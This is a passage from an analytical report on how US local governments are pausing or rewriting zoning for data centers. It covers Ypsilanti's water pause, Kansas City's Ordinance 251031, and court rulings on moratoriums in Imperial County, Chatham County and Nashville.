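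Other communities completed their rules. Oakland Charter Township adopted an ordinance on 12 May that allows data centers in one research and development district with a special permit. Mason, near Lansing, had a new zoning district in place after a pause of only four weeks, but opponents suspended the ordinance with a petition and the council then repealed it by four votes to two. At the end of April the city had neither a pause nor new rules, according to mjbommar. By August, a landowner outside the city had applied for annexation in connection with a proposed data center.

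Mason's council had written its rules well within the time allowed but had not won over enough residents. In Georgia, DeKalb County's commissioners rejected a draft for a similar reason. A longer pause gives officials more time to build support, but residents who want a ban may still reject anything less.

Communities were still adopting pauses late in the year. Garfield Township, near Traverse City, approved a one-year pause in August that can be extended by six months. It will affect a small data center whose developer had recently submitted a site plan, according to The Ticker, a local news outlet. In November, Alpena Township, on Lake Huron, stopped accepting data center applications for a year, according to The Alpena News' *Alpena Township approves one-year data center moratorium* (2026).

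Delhi Township, south of Lansing, was more direct. In late October, days after developers announced that they were exploring a site there, local officials urged them to "cease all efforts", according to *Michigan township rejects data center pitch before talks even begin* (House, 2026). Such a request carries political weight, but unlike a moratorium, it does not by itself stop a developer from applying.

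### Refusing water instead of permits

The University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory planned a $1.2 billion computing facility in Ypsilanti Township, east of Ann Arbor. A zoning moratorium would not have stopped it, because the university, as a public institution, is exempt from local zoning.

The township board instead asked for action from the Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority, which supplies drinking water and sewer service to several communities. On 22 April 2026, the authority approved a 12-month pause on serving data centers. Two township officials, Supervisor Brenda Stumbo and Trustee Gloria Peterson, sit on the authority's board.

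The authority will not provide or promise water or sewer service to hyperscale and mid-size data centers, AI computing facilities or high-performance computing centers until it finishes several studies, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan utility OKs 12-month ban on supplying water for data centers*. The university calls its project a "high-performance computing facility", so a pause on "data centers" alone could have led to a dispute over whether it covered the project.

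Stumbo said that two large data centers "could take our capacity just like that," leaving too little for new homes and businesses. The available figures only partly support this. The university said its facility could use up to 500,000 gallons of water a day, and a data center that Thor Equities proposed in nearby Augusta Township could reportedly use 1 million. The authority's wastewater plant has an estimated 4 to 5 million gallons a day to spare. Even if both sent all that water to the sewer, they would use roughly a third of the spare capacity.

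That is still a large share for two customers, and the authority's last wastewater plan dates from 2018. Drinking water could also run short before sewer capacity does. A new study would therefore be useful, but the township also had objections unrelated to water. It had formally opposed the university's project anywhere in the township, partly because of Los Alamos's nuclear weapons research. A Los Alamos official had said the facility would be used for that research.

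The water pause applies throughout the authority's service area, which extends beyond any one township's zoning. Augusta Township had approved rezoning for the Thor project despite strong local opposition, but the site is in the service area, so the developer could not get a water commitment there either. Residents who opposed the project welcomed this, but it also let a regional utility hold up a decision made by their own elected board.

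A developer with enough money and a suitable site could get around this kind of pause by supplying its own water. The plans for The Barn include its own water and wastewater treatment plants, but both still needed state permits in June. Supplying water would be harder on a site without a good source of groundwater.

In August, Ypsilanti Township also adopted a six-month pause on large utility structures tied to the university's project (Braddock, 2026, *Ypsilanti Township approves moratorium on large utility structures*). The township could not use zoning against the university, but it could try to delay the infrastructure the facility would need.

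## Kansas City, Missouri: new approval rules instead of a pause

Kansas City had between 30 and 36 data centers in January 2026, far more than had been found in Madison or New Orleans, including a hyperscale campus that Meta had partly opened in August 2025. The city kept taking applications under its old rules while planners spent about seven months revising the zoning code. On 15 January, the council unanimously adopted the revision as Ordinance 251031.

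The ordinance bars data centers from most office and shopping districts and requires special use permits downtown. In manufacturing districts, where a very large campus fits most easily, developers can still build by right if they meet new standards.

### The rules before 2026

KCUR's report that developers could build by right in most of the city was accurate for manufacturing districts but overstated for other areas. In March 2024 the council had set standards for communications service establishments, the category that covered data centers, in office, business and downtown districts. They appear in Zoneomics' *Use Regulations*, a copy of part of the city code on a commercial website:

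- up to 8,000 square feet: allowed by right
- over 8,000 but under 40,000: special use permit
- 40,000 or more: review of a development plan, which shows the layout and design of the whole project
- any size: no ground-floor space in a building within 50 feet of the street

In 2024, the council wanted to allow these businesses in more districts because they had little effect on neighboring properties. It kept them off the ground floor because they attract few pedestrians. Less than two years later, it was reducing the number of districts open to data centers.

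The 2024 standards did not apply in manufacturing districts, where the code allowed communications service establishments of any size by right. Data centers were also an approved use in R-80, a low-density residential district, according to a representative of several local developers. Land in both districts was more useful to hyperscale developers than downtown office space.

### Seven months of drafting

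Kansas City's planners began by looking at large industrial buildings in general. The city's comprehensive plan, the KC Spirit Playbook, recommends assessing "large format uses" such as warehouses, distribution centers and data centers, which use a lot of land and energy but employ few people. According to the city, neighbors had complained about truck traffic, building design and strain on utilities.

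In June 2025, planners asked for comments on draft standards for industrial buildings of 300,000 square feet or more. The council later adopted a threshold of 500,000, so the final standards exclude a 400,000-square-foot warehouse that the draft would have covered.

Developers still thought the rules went too far. At a City Plan Commission hearing on 1 October, Aaron Schmidt of the developer Hunt Midwest said his team had worked with planners on the wording, but that the rules needed more revision and could deter investors. Jim McClure, who represented several developers, objected that the city would stop allowing data centers in R-80 districts but still allow mines and large radio towers there, the UMKC Center for Neighborhoods reported. McClure was right that this was inconsistent, but it was a better reason to review the rules on mines than to keep allowing data centers in a residential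 district.

The commission recommended the ordinance on 5 November. By the time a council committee heard it on 9 December, the main pressure was coming from residents. Dozens spoke at the hearing, and hundreds had asked Mayor Quinton Lucas to delay data center development, Ledonne reported in *Data, Dollars and Demand*, a series by the Kansas City television station KSHB. Many residents wanted environmental assessments, annual reports, and limits on energy and water use. Jennifer Reinhardt, the lead planner, said these would have to be added in later amendments.

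The committee held the ordinance until January. In the meantime, Jensen Adams, the city's chief environmental officer, told members that data centers in Kansas City used six times as much energy as the municipal government, Smart Cities Dive reported.

The revised version that the committee approved on 13 January added a requirement that developers show that utilities could serve their projects. It also amended the definition of a communications service establishment, according to tldrgov's meeting summary, *Neighborhood Planning and Development Committee* (2026). This was presumably to stop developers from using the old category to avoid the new rules. Madison had dealt with the same problem by including telecommunications centers in its pause.

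Leaving the old rules in force during the drafting was risky because developers could keep filing new applications under them, which a pause in the summer of 2025 would have prevented. That August, Port KC, the city's port authority and one of its main economic development agencies, announced a $100 billion campus of six hyperscale data centers in the Northland, the part of the city north of the Missouri River.

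### Where data centers can go now

Press accounts differ on which projects need special approval. KCUR reported that data centers under 500,000 square feet would need a special use permit and that larger ones would count as "Large Format Uses". Smart Cities Dive reported that larger data centers would need the council's approval. In December, Ledonne wrote that applicants would go through an industrial zoning process instead of the more rigorous special use process.

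The use tables in the amended code, as published by Zoneomics, show that a project's zoning district matters more than its size:

| District | Before, as a communications service establishment | Now, as a data center |
|---|---|---|
| Office (O) and lighter business (B1 to B3) | By right up to 8,000 sq ft, then a special use permit or development plan | Prohibited |
| Heavy business (B4) | Same | Special use permit, with a maximum of 25,000 sq ft |
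| Downtown core and downtown mixed-use | Same | Special use permit |
| Downtown residential | Same | No entry in the table, so apparently prohibited |
| Manufacturing (M1 to M4) | By right | By right, subject to new standards |

Ledonne's description is therefore the most accurate for manufacturing districts. The council still votes when a developer needs to rezone land, and KCUR reported that the council would have the final say on most data centers. But if a company already has land zoned for manufacturing and its project meets the standards, the use tables do not require a special use permit for a data center of any size. Officials may review the plans, but in principle they cannot refuse the project just because they would prefer another use.

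"Large Format Uses" is a set of standards that also applies to large factories and warehouses, and it has no separate line in the tables. A data center over the threshold must meet both these standards and those for data centers.

The 25,000-square-foot limit in heavy business districts comes from an existing rule for industrial establishments. It now applies to data centers because the ordinance reclassified them from commercial to industrial uses. The limit is much tighter than KCUR suggested when it reported that larger data centers could go in those districts with a special use permit.

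The code also lets the city issue a special use permit for a use that the zoning district otherwise prohibits, if the use would occupy an officially designated historic landmark. In theory, a data center could move into a landmark on a neighborhood shopping street.

City Manager Mario Vasquez told the council that Kansas City seemed to be "at the cutting edge of regulation" and that many other city managers had asked for copies of the ordinance. St. Louis was working on its own text amendment, according to its *Proposed Data Center Regulations*, and other cities later chose case-by-case approval too. A city that copied Kansas City's use tables would have firm control over data centers on its shopping streets but much less on its industrial land.

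### The new standards

The December draft required a traffic study for large format uses and banned noise, vibration, dust, odors and stray light detectable beyond the property line. It also required buffers between homes and the noisier parts of a site, such as loading bays and mechanical equipment. The UMKC Center for Neighborhoods reported that buildings within 100 feet of a residential or downtown district would have to meet design standards, with options such as green roofs and solar panels. KCUR reported that the adopted version includes noise limits and minimum distances from the property line.

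Taken literally, a ban on detectable noise is stricter than the 55-decibel limit that Saline Township negotiated for The Barn. It could also be harder to enforce, because a meter can measure decibels but not whether a neighbor can detect a sound. A low hum may be audible on a quiet night but not during the day.

The ordinance also requires will-serve letters from the city's water department, KC Water, and the electric utility Evergy. The City of Kansas City, Missouri says developers must provide these letters when they apply, for all data centers and all large format uses, although Smart Cities Dive described this as a requirement for larger data centers.

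The letters should stop a developer from getting approval for a project that the utilities cannot supply. They do not limit how much power or water a data center uses, and they do not protect other customers from the cost of new equipment. Evergy earns money by selling electricity, so it has little reason to turn away a large customer it can serve. City staff had already said Kansas City had enough infrastructure for the expected growth in demand, and KC Water had announced a second treatment plant. New Orleans had relied on similar letters, and its planning staff concluded that the city needed a fuller review.

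### A downtown office floor and a Northland campus

Under the 2024 rules, a company that wanted to put a 20,000-square-foot data center in an office building in the downtown core needed a special use permit and could not use the ground floor if the building was close to the street. The new rules still require the permit, as well as letters from the utilities, but they allow the data center to occupy up to half of the ground floor.

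The ordinance changes more for a very small project. The company could previously have opened a 6,000-square-foot data center in the same building by right, but now it would need a special use permit. In a neighborhood shopping district, it could no longer open either data center unless the historic building exception applied.

If another company built a million-square-foot campus on manufacturing land in the Northland, the campus would draw about 200 MW at the power density of Project Sail in Georgia. The company could still build by right, as it could under the old rules, but it would now have to provide the traffic study and utility letters, control noise at the property line, and meet the buffer and design standards. These requirements could raise the cost and change the layout, but they don't give the city a general power to reject the project.

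The change would be much larger if the campus were on R-80 land. Data centers are no longer an approved use there, so the company would have to persuade the council to rezone the property. The ordinance therefore gives residents the most new influence over hyperscale projects on residential and rural land at the edge of the city.

The 500,000-square-foot threshold is also much higher than limits elsewhere. A data center just below it would fall into Kansas City's smaller class but could draw about 100 MW at Project Sail's density. It would be more than six times the maximum size allowed under the Madison and New Orleans proposals.

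### What residents and the industry wanted

Residents' main demand was a special use permit for every data center. Sunrise Movement Kansas City's letter campaign, *Tell City Council to require special use permits for all data centers*, told supporters that each project would then have to go through the council. The permit process would have given the public a hearing, but the code appears to leave decisions on special use permits to the Board of Zoning Adjustment, not the council. Residents might therefore have had less influence over elected officials than the campaign implied.

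More than 100 people submitted online testimony, and most wanted stricter rules. KC Data Center Watchdog, a group that opposes data center development in the area, also wanted tighter control of water use. Brooke Bowlin, one of its organizers, had asked for a separate zoning category for data centers, which the ordinance created. She called the ordinance "just the first step". Councilmember Eric Bunch, who said the council had received thousands of emails, agreed that there was more to do, particularly on environmental effects.

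Justin Murray, an architect, was one of the few people to testify against the ordinance in January. His firm, Bell/Knott & Associates, specializes in data centers and has built at least three in the area. He called the rules "shortsighted, poorly defined" and unlikely to reduce energy or water use. He also warned that developers would go elsewhere and take construction jobs and tax revenue with them.

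Murray was right about energy and water, since the ordinance limits neither. His complaint about definitions also has some basis. The December draft defined a data center as a building "dedicated to" handling digital data. An office tower with servers on two floors might not meet that definition, but the ground-floor limit makes sense only if data centers can share a building with other uses. His warning about lost investment is less convincing, because developers can still build by right in every manufacturing district.

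### Port KC and tax incentives

Besides zoning, residents objected to Port KC's power to grant large tax breaks without public approval. The new ordinance does not change that power.

KCUR reported that Port KC had given data centers more than $100 billion in tax breaks. That figure is almost certainly too high, because the same article gives $100 billion as the size of the entire Northland campus announced in August 2025. Port KC's chief executive, Jon Stephens, said the campus would improve infrastructure, support workforce training and education, and create high-value jobs.

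Katie Currid, another organizer with KC Data Center Watchdog, asked why the public could not see what it was getting for the incentives. "I should be able to know why my power bill went up," she said. The group also wanted Missouri to end its sales tax exemption for data centers.

Councilmember Nathan Willett also called for more scrutiny of Port KC. In December he had said there was "more public engagement on a Wendy's on North Oak" than on a billion-dollar data center. The ordinance partly addresses this complaint by requiring public feedback on development plans, but residents who comment on a building's design may still have no say in how much tax it pays.

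Willett and two colleagues, Ryana Parks-Shaw and Melissa Patterson Hazley, sponsored a resolution that told the city manager to study data centers' effects and review the city's incentive policies. tldrgov (2026) lists it on the council's agenda for 29 January, and the council passed it. The mayor had also introduced a resolution on 15 January to create an oversight board, nicknamed the "Super Board", to coordinate the policies of the city's economic development bodies. tldrgov's *Council* (2026) shows that the council sent the mayor's resolution to committee. Neither measure immediately restricted what Port KC could offer a data center.

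### A moratorium for detention centers only

On the day it adopted the data center rules, the council also passed a five-year moratorium on detention facilities that the city does not own or run. Press reports had named Kansas City as a possible site for a detention facility for up to 10,000 people. The moratorium lasts until 15 January 2031 and covers pending applications as well as new ones, according to the City of Kansas City's *Kansas City Passes Moratorium on Non-Municipal Detention Facilities* (2026). Madison's data center pause, by contrast, covers only new applications.

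The council therefore knew how to pause a type of development but chose not to pause data centers. The most likely reason is that city leaders wanted data centers on better terms but did not want a mass detention facility at all. When Ledonne asked the mayor in December whether more hyperscale projects were coming, the mayor said "the answer may be yes".

The zoning rules were also ready by January, so a pause would have been less useful for them than in mid-2025, when drafting began. The council could still have paused large projects after the vote while staff worked on energy and water rules. It was open to using pauses for planning. In July 2026, one of its committees backed a halt of up to 14 months on sales of city-owned land in the historic 18th and Vine District.

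### The downtown tower

The first prominent dispute under the new rules was over a 20-story data center at 10th and Central streets, in the Quality Hill neighborhood. The developer, Revitalization Unlimited of Miami, wanted to build a 384-foot tower on the site of the century-old Western Newspaper Union building. Before the hearing, Mayor Lucas said he was "always interested in welcoming new businesses to town", according to Flatland's *Nick's Picks*.

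On 5 August 2026, the City Plan Commission voted 6–0 against the project. Fifty-five people spoke at the meeting, and commissioners said they had received 475 letters opposing the tower and none supporting it, according to KCUR's *Kansas City officials denied a plan for downtown data center*. Residents objected to the noise, the environmental risks and the loss of the old building. Ethan Starr, who runs the nonprofit Historic Kansas City, said the developer had recorded a legal agreement on 31 December to protect the building permanently and then proposed in March to demolish it.

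Chris Miller, a partner at Revitalization Unlimited, said many of the objections were "not founded in fact" and asked for time to commission an independent impact study, but the commissioners did not think they needed one. Commissioner Matt Hasek said the tower was "not a productive use of downtown space" and that the existing building had almost twice the tower's productive capacity. A study might have answered residents' questions about noise and power, but it would not have addressed Hasek's objection to this use of downtown space.

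The developer could still ask the council to override the commission. Lucas said a reversal was "highly unlikely" and that he would not support one. The developer's chief executive, Steve Austin, said the company was considering its next steps.

The refusal shows that Kansas City officials will turn down a data center when they have discretion, but it is weak evidence that the new ordinance changed the outcome. The old code already required a development plan review for a downtown data center of 40,000 square feet or more. A 20-story tower would reach that size with only 2,000 square feet per floor, so it would almost certainly have needed a review anyway. The special use permit requirement gives officials a firmer basis for objecting to the use itself. The complaint that a data center was an unproductive use of the site would be much weaker on manufacturing land.

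### A task force and a county pause

In July 2026, Willett proposed another response, a Data Center Transparency Task Force that would recommend policies on transparency, protection for utility customers, community benefits, city revenue and other subjects. A council committee held the ordinance until 11 August, according to the UMKC Center for Neighborhoods (2026). Protection for utility customers was still a subject for recommendations seven months after planners had promised further amendments on energy and water.

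Sunrise Movement KC and KC Data Center Watchdog opposed the task force as written. Bowlin said they feared that elected leaders would use it "as an excuse" to delay real protections. By then the groups wanted a complete ban on data centers in the city, whereas in January they had sought only special use permits. It is unclear whether the council created the task force.

Jackson County, which includes much of Kansas City, did adopt a moratorium. Sean Smith, the vice chair of the county legislature, proposed a 120-day halt on applications for data centers and large battery storage sites while the county updated its rules. His ordinance cited the rapid spread of data centers and "widespread community opposition". He introduced it about a month after the city of Independence, also in Jackson County, approved $6 billion in tax breaks for a $150 billion AI data center. Government Technology's *County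 Near Kansas City Considers Data Center Zoning Change* reports that Independence residents had collected about 5,000 signatures to force a public vote on the tax breaks, but a judge ruled against them.

The county legislature eventually chose a data center moratorium of six months instead of 120 days, and it expires in December 2026. Smith's proposal covered only unincorporated land, so it would not have stopped the Independence project or any in Kansas City. Most of the Northland is in Clay and Platte counties, outside Jackson County.

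## How a gap in the zoning code justifies a pause, and the legal limits

Kansas City's planners kept accepting applications while they rewrote the zoning code. Officials in the places that paused thought this was too risky, and they generally made the same argument:

- The zoning code does not name data centers.
- Without specific rules, the city may have to approve a data center in an unsuitable place.
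- A developer who applies before the rules change may gain a vested right to the old ones.
- A short freeze keeps developers from applying while staff write new rules.

The argument for a pause is strong where the existing code allows large data centers by right and state law protects developers from later zoning changes once they apply. A pause accomplishes less where either condition is missing. A gap in the code may also not be enough to defend a moratorium in court. In 2026, judges in California and North Carolina sided with developers who had challenged data center moratoriums.

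### What silence in a code means

A zoning code that does not mention data centers may still allow them. Madison and Kansas City fitted them into older categories, so developers could build under those rules. New Orleans's permitting department instead interpreted the same kind of omission as a prohibition.

The zoning code in Bulloch County, in southeast Georgia, could be read as either allowing or prohibiting data centers. In May 2026, commissioners met to consider extending the county's 90-day pause, and one of them, Toby Conner, wanted to put "a flat 'no'" on data centers instead. The county attorney, Jeff Akins, replied that arguably "they're not allowed now", according to The Georgia Virtue's *Bulloch Commissioners Voice Opposition to Data Centers, Vote to Extend Moratorium* (2026). But he added that the code had a provision for cryptocurrency mining centers, which he considered a type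 of data center. A developer could have argued that this provision covered its project too.

A moratorium can be useful even where the code already bars data centers. Staff may be wrong about what the code means, and an appeals board or a court can overrule them. A moratorium can also stop requests to rezone land or amend the code, which an ordinary prohibition does not. And it can cover a company that applies to build offices and then fills them with servers, an evasion that worried Morrell in New Orleans.

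A moratorium also gives officials time to fix a zoning code that bars data centers everywhere only because its drafters didn't think to list them. Such a ban could lead to a claim of exclusionary zoning. Officials can defend a temporary pause, with a commitment to write rules, more easily than an unintended permanent ban.

However, officials can weaken their own position when they explain why they need the pause. In Imperial County, California, the developer IVCM sued over a moratorium adopted in June 2026. IVCM's *Verified Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2026) cited the county's own findings that the code permitted data centers by right and that applications were already pending. Griffin's council made a different concession when it wrote that it could not prohibit data centers altogether. Marengo Township, in southern Michigan, was more careful. Its *Ordinance Establishing Data Center Moratorium*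 (2026) recorded that the township's code did not define or regulate data centers, without conceding that the code allowed them.

Bulloch's commissioners voted 5–0 to extend the pause to 31 December 2026, then 5–0 to have staff draft a complete ban. A ban would end the doubt about what the code means, but it could lead to a lawsuit. Andover Township, New Jersey, already faces one over its outright ban, according to *Data Center Bans & Moratoriums*, an overview by the law firm Napoli Shkolnik.

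### Where an unsuitable project could get through

Many of the largest projects need a decision from elected officials as well as a permit. QTS needed the village of DeForest to annex farmland, and MS Solar Grid Data needed New Orleans to rezone two residential plots. Officials could refuse both requests under their existing codes, without a moratorium, though a refusal can lead to a lawsuit, as it did in Saline Township.

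The case for a pause is strongest where the zoning code already allows data centers by right. Cities and towns have much less control over that land, especially since an old code may have no standards for cooling equipment noise or backup generators.

Zoning gaps can also involve existing buildings. City of Savannah officials wrote that developers were increasingly interested in converting large warehouses into data centers, and that the zoning code had no specific standards for these conversions. Their draft moratorium would cover new data centers of 10 MW or more and large warehouse conversions of any power level. To stop developers from splitting up a project, the city would add together the power of data centers that stood within 1,000 feet of each other, shared equipment or had the same owner.

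New zoning rules can only solve problems that zoning covers. Officials in places like Madison who justify a pause mainly by the strain on the grid will have no direct power to address that strain when the pause ends.

### When a developer can hold a city to the old rules

Wisconsin courts recognize a vested right as soon as a developer files a building permit application that meets the zoning rules in force. A state statute, section 66.10015, also requires local governments to judge development applications by the requirements that applied on the filing date. Georgia courts take a similar approach to building permits.

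Michigan developers generally have to wait much longer to be protected from new rules. They usually need a permit and must have started substantial construction, so a city can normally apply new rules to an application it has already received. Courts can make an exception if officials changed the rules in bad faith to defeat a particular project.

The fear that developers will rush to file applications therefore justifies a pause better in Madison or Griffin than in Northville or the City of Saline. But without a pause, a Michigan city might still have to approve a by-right project before its new rules were ready, and the developer could then start building.

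Suppose two companies each apply to build a 50,000-square-foot data center that would draw 10 MW. Their applications are complete and identical, except that one company files the day before a pause begins and the other the day after.

| Place | Filed the day before | Filed the day after |
|---|---|---|
| Madison | Staff process it under the old rules | No zoning certificate during the pause |
| New Orleans | Staff process it under the old code, which they had already read as not allowing data centers | City agencies refuse it |
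| City of Saline | Probably frozen, because staff may not consider or approve applications | Staff may not accept it |
| Savannah (draft) | On hold until the pause ends, but keeps its filing date | Staff may not accept it |
| Imperial County, California | Staff process it but cannot approve it | Same |

A freeze can start with the council's vote or days later. New Orleans began refusing applications as soon as its council passed the motion, but Madison's ordinance took effect 11 days after the vote, so a company that applied in between would still have come under the old rules.

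In Madison, the company that filed first could hold the city to the old code even after the council adopted stricter rules. In the City of Saline, filing first might not help, because the company would not have started building and the city could apply its new rules to both companies. In Savannah, the preserved filing date would presumably help the first company argue for the old rules, but that company would still have to wait five months or more for an answer.

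Few companies could file a complete application in time without preparation, because a sketch or a letter of interest doesn't count as one. The risk is greatest where a developer has already bought land and drawn up plans, and a sudden pause there is also most likely to lead to a lawsuit.

### Why a temporary freeze is not automatically a taking

Local governments regulate land under the police power, the general authority of states to protect public health, safety and welfare. The main federal limit on a moratorium is the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A regulation can count as a taking even if the government never occupies the land, particularly if the regulation leaves the owner with no economically viable use of the land.

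In April 2002, the US Supreme Court applied this rule to moratoriums in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*. The agency, which covers the California and Nevada sides of Lake Tahoe, had sharply limited development from 1981 because runoff was clouding the water. It needed more time than expected to write a regional plan, and its two moratoriums lasted 32 months in total. Several hundred landowners sued for compensation.

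The landowners lost *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). According to ELR's summary of the decision, a moratorium during the preparation of a land use plan is not a *per se* taking, meaning one that automatically requires compensation. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that delay was only one factor, according to CP&DR, a California planning publication. The justices set no maximum length, which Dumas praised in a law review article on the case, but Stevens suggested that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism".

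Courts therefore look at each case separately. They mainly consider:

- how much the regulation costs the owner
- whether it upsets expectations on which the owner had reasonably based an investment
- the character of the government's action, including its purpose and whether officials acted in good faith

The January pauses look fairly safe by these standards. Most lasted a year or less, and owners could still use their land for anything else the zoning code allowed. The Lake Tahoe moratoriums stopped almost all building on the affected land. An owner's best argument would usually be that the pause defeated its expectations, for example if it had spent millions of dollars after officials told it that a data center was allowed.

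Chief Justice William Rehnquist dissented because he thought the delay at Lake Tahoe had really lasted almost six years. But he accepted that ordinary planning delays do not normally require compensation. He wrote that background principles of state property law can keep such a delay from being a taking (Rehnquist, 2002, *Supreme Court Dissenting Opinion III*, an excerpt from his dissent). A one-year pause on a single land use could probably survive under his approach too.

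Some governments have added exceptions to protect themselves from takings claims. Marengo Township would let a landowner apply for a waiver if the board extended its one-year moratorium and the extension would cause "immediate and irreparable harm". Savannah's draft would let the city manager make an exception for an owner who would otherwise lose all viable use of the land. The owner would also have to meet several other conditions, including providing financial guarantees for any infrastructure the project needed. An owner with a strong takings claim might not qualify, so the exception protects the city less than it seems to.

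A hold with no end date is riskier. In August 2026, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan and Tennessee, ruled in *SW Nashville EB Owner, LLC v. Metro. Gov't of Nashville*, a case that did not involve a data center. The owner had applied for a permit for a use that the law expressly allowed, and the city had put an indefinite hold on the development. The owner sued in May 2024, but a lower court dismissed the claims as premature because the city had never made a final decision.

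The appeals court disagreed and held that the takings claim was ripe, meaning ready for a court to hear, according to Inverse Condemnation (2026), a property law blog. The ruling meant that a city could not avoid a takings case simply by refusing to give the owner an answer, though it did not decide whether the city owed any money. A moratorium with a fixed end date and a schedule for new rules is easier to distinguish from that kind of refusal.

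### Georgia's billboard case

Georgia's leading case on moratoriums involves Roswell itself. After a court struck down the city's sign ordinance as unconstitutional, Roswell temporarily stopped accepting billboard applications. Outdoor Systems filed four applications during the month the moratorium was in effect. When the city did not approve them, the company asked for a writ of mandamus, a court order requiring officials to carry out a legal duty.

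The trial judge ruled for Outdoor Systems because Roswell had not given the public the notice that Georgia's Zoning Procedures Law requires before a zoning decision. The Georgia Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *City of Roswell v. Outdoor Systems, Inc* (Fletcher, 2001). The chief justice wrote for the majority that a temporary moratorium was not a "final legislative action", so the notice rules did not apply.

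Not all of the justices in *City of Roswell v. Outdoor Systems, Inc.* accepted this reasoning. In a special concurrence, one agreed with the result but wrote that the majority had invented an exemption for "reasonable interim action" that was not in the statute. Justice Carley dissented. He thought the moratorium was a zoning decision and that the law's purpose was to guarantee the public fair procedures.

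The case gives Georgia cities good support for a short emergency pause without a hearing, such as the one Roswell adopted in January 2026, but less for a long series of renewals. Roswell's billboard moratorium lasted about a month, but its data center pause grew to eight months, and DeKalb County committed to about 15. At some point a judge could decide that a pause was no longer an interim measure and that the county should have followed the full procedure.

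A procedural mistake can leave a local government unable to block a project. *Zoning Cases*, an online review of Georgia precedents, describes a county that denied a permit because its zoning allowed only agriculture. The Georgia Supreme Court found that the county had not followed the required procedures when it adopted its zoning ordinance. The ordinance was therefore invalid, no legal restrictions applied to the land, and the owner could get a court order requiring approval. If a judge struck down only a moratorium, the older zoning code would still apply, but a developer whose project that code allowed by right could ask for a similar order.

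The safer course is to hold a hearing before a long extension, as Bulloch County did. Its commissioners extended the pause by more than seven months, although the planning director said a zoning amendment usually took about two. Akins told the commissioners they could lift the pause early if they finished the amendment.

### Wisconsin, Louisiana and Michigan

Wisconsin's statute on development moratoriums, section 66.1002, probably does not govern Madison's pause. It covers moratoriums on rezoning land or dividing it into lots, whereas Madison withholds zoning certificates. A municipality that uses the statute must hold a hearing and obtain a written report from an engineer, or in some cases a public health professional, on the shortage or threat it wants to prevent. The moratorium can last up to 12 months and be extended by up to six more.

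Wisconsin also lets cities adopt interim zoning for up to two years, but only if they do not yet have a zoning ordinance. Madison has had one for decades, so its pause seems to depend on the city's general power to amend its zoning code. A developer could argue that by setting strict conditions for some moratoriums, the legislature meant to rule out others. The city could answer that the pause is a zoning amendment that temporarily changes the rules for one land use. The city's argument seems stronger, especially because the Plan Commission reviewed the pause and the council adopted it by ordinance.

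In Louisiana, the state constitution lets local governments regulate land use, subject to uniform procedures in state law. New Orleans also has a home rule charter, which gives the city broad powers over its own affairs. Under the charter, the planning commission considers zoning changes and the council makes the final decision. The same process applies to interim zoning districts.

New Orleans also has a favorable precedent in *Schafer v. City of New Orleans* (1984), in which a federal appeals court upheld the city's temporary moratorium on fast-food restaurants in one area. The data center pause was legally weaker before August 2026 because until then it rested on a motion alone. A developer might argue that a motion cannot override the zoning code, but the council was using a power that the code created.

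Michigan's rules are less certain. The Michigan Zoning Enabling Act has no general provision for moratoriums. It allows interim zoning only while a community prepares its first zoning ordinance, so most communities have to rely on powers implied by the act or on their general authority.

Michigan local governments may also need an ordinance, rather than a resolution, to suspend their zoning codes, because the state's courts have generally required them to change an ordinance by passing another one. Northville used an ordinance, but the City of Saline used a resolution. If a judge held that a resolution was not enough, Saline's staff would have to process applications under the existing code.

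That would be less damaging in Michigan than in a state where a developer's rights vest when the developer files an application. Saline could probably still apply new rules if it adopted them before the developer had a permit and had begun substantial construction. Marengo Township's board nonetheless chose the safer form and adopted its pause as an ordinance. It published a summary in a local newspaper and included a provision that allows an extension by resolution.

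### What judges have decided

By early December 2026, judges had ruled on data center moratoriums in at least three places. All three had acted after January.

A court ruling in Imperial County, California, is the clearest test of the zoning-gap argument. County supervisors adopted a 45-day moratorium on 16 June and extended it in July to a full year. Staff could still process applications but not approve them (inewsource, 2026). California law allows such an emergency moratorium only if officials find a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare. The court ruled that the county had not provided enough evidence of one (Dodd, 2026).

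Imperial County (2026) announced on 28 August that the court had directed it to set the moratorium aside. Three days later, county officials said they were drafting a replacement to address the court's concerns. The data center still needed an environmental review, so the ruling did not clear it for construction.

This decision suggests that, in California, needing time to study data centers is not enough to justify an emergency freeze. It would not bind courts in the states where local governments passed the January pauses, and those states do not all require the same finding. But it is a warning to any local government that calls its pause an "emergency", as Roswell did, without evidence of an urgent problem.

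IVCM had also complained of unequal treatment. The county let companies make, sell and repair computers in industrial zones with no setback, but froze the use of the same hardware for data processing. The comparison is not very persuasive, because thousands of servers running day and night need far more power and cooling than a computer repair shop.

In North Carolina, Chatham County adopted a 12-month moratorium on 11 February 2026. Eco TIP, which was planning a 750 MW project that included cryptocurrency mining, sued in the spring, claiming vested rights because it had spent more than $11 million and obtained county approvals, according to North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026). Eco TIP's *Complaint* (2026) also alleged that the county had rushed the moratorium, kept the company "in the dark" and broken several procedural rules.

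The company also argued that a state statute exempted its project even if the moratorium was valid. North Carolina's moratorium law generally protects projects that already have certain approvals, including those on which a developer has spent substantial sums in good faith. A state judge exempted the developer, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. It is unclear whether the moratorium still applies to other companies.

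Nashville's government has done better so far. The developer DC BLOX wanted to build a data center next to the Nashville Zoo, and more than 500,000 people signed a petition against it. Nashville Scene reported that on 21 July the Metro Council unanimously paused data center permits until 1 December and adopted strict permanent rules at the same meeting. DC BLOX sued in federal court on 11 August. Axios' *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium* (2026) reported that the company called the pause a "targeted attack" and argued that its rights had vested when it applied for permits, because the rules then allowed a data center on the site.

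The judge dismissed the suit without prejudice, so the company can try again. One reason was that DC BLOX had been inconsistent about which property interest it claimed, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. According to Byrom (2026), in *DC Blox Lawsuit Thrown Out By Judge, Preliminary Injunction Denied*, the judge also denied a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the pause during the case, and gave the company 21 days to refile some claims. The ruling therefore leaves largely open whether the moratorium was lawful.

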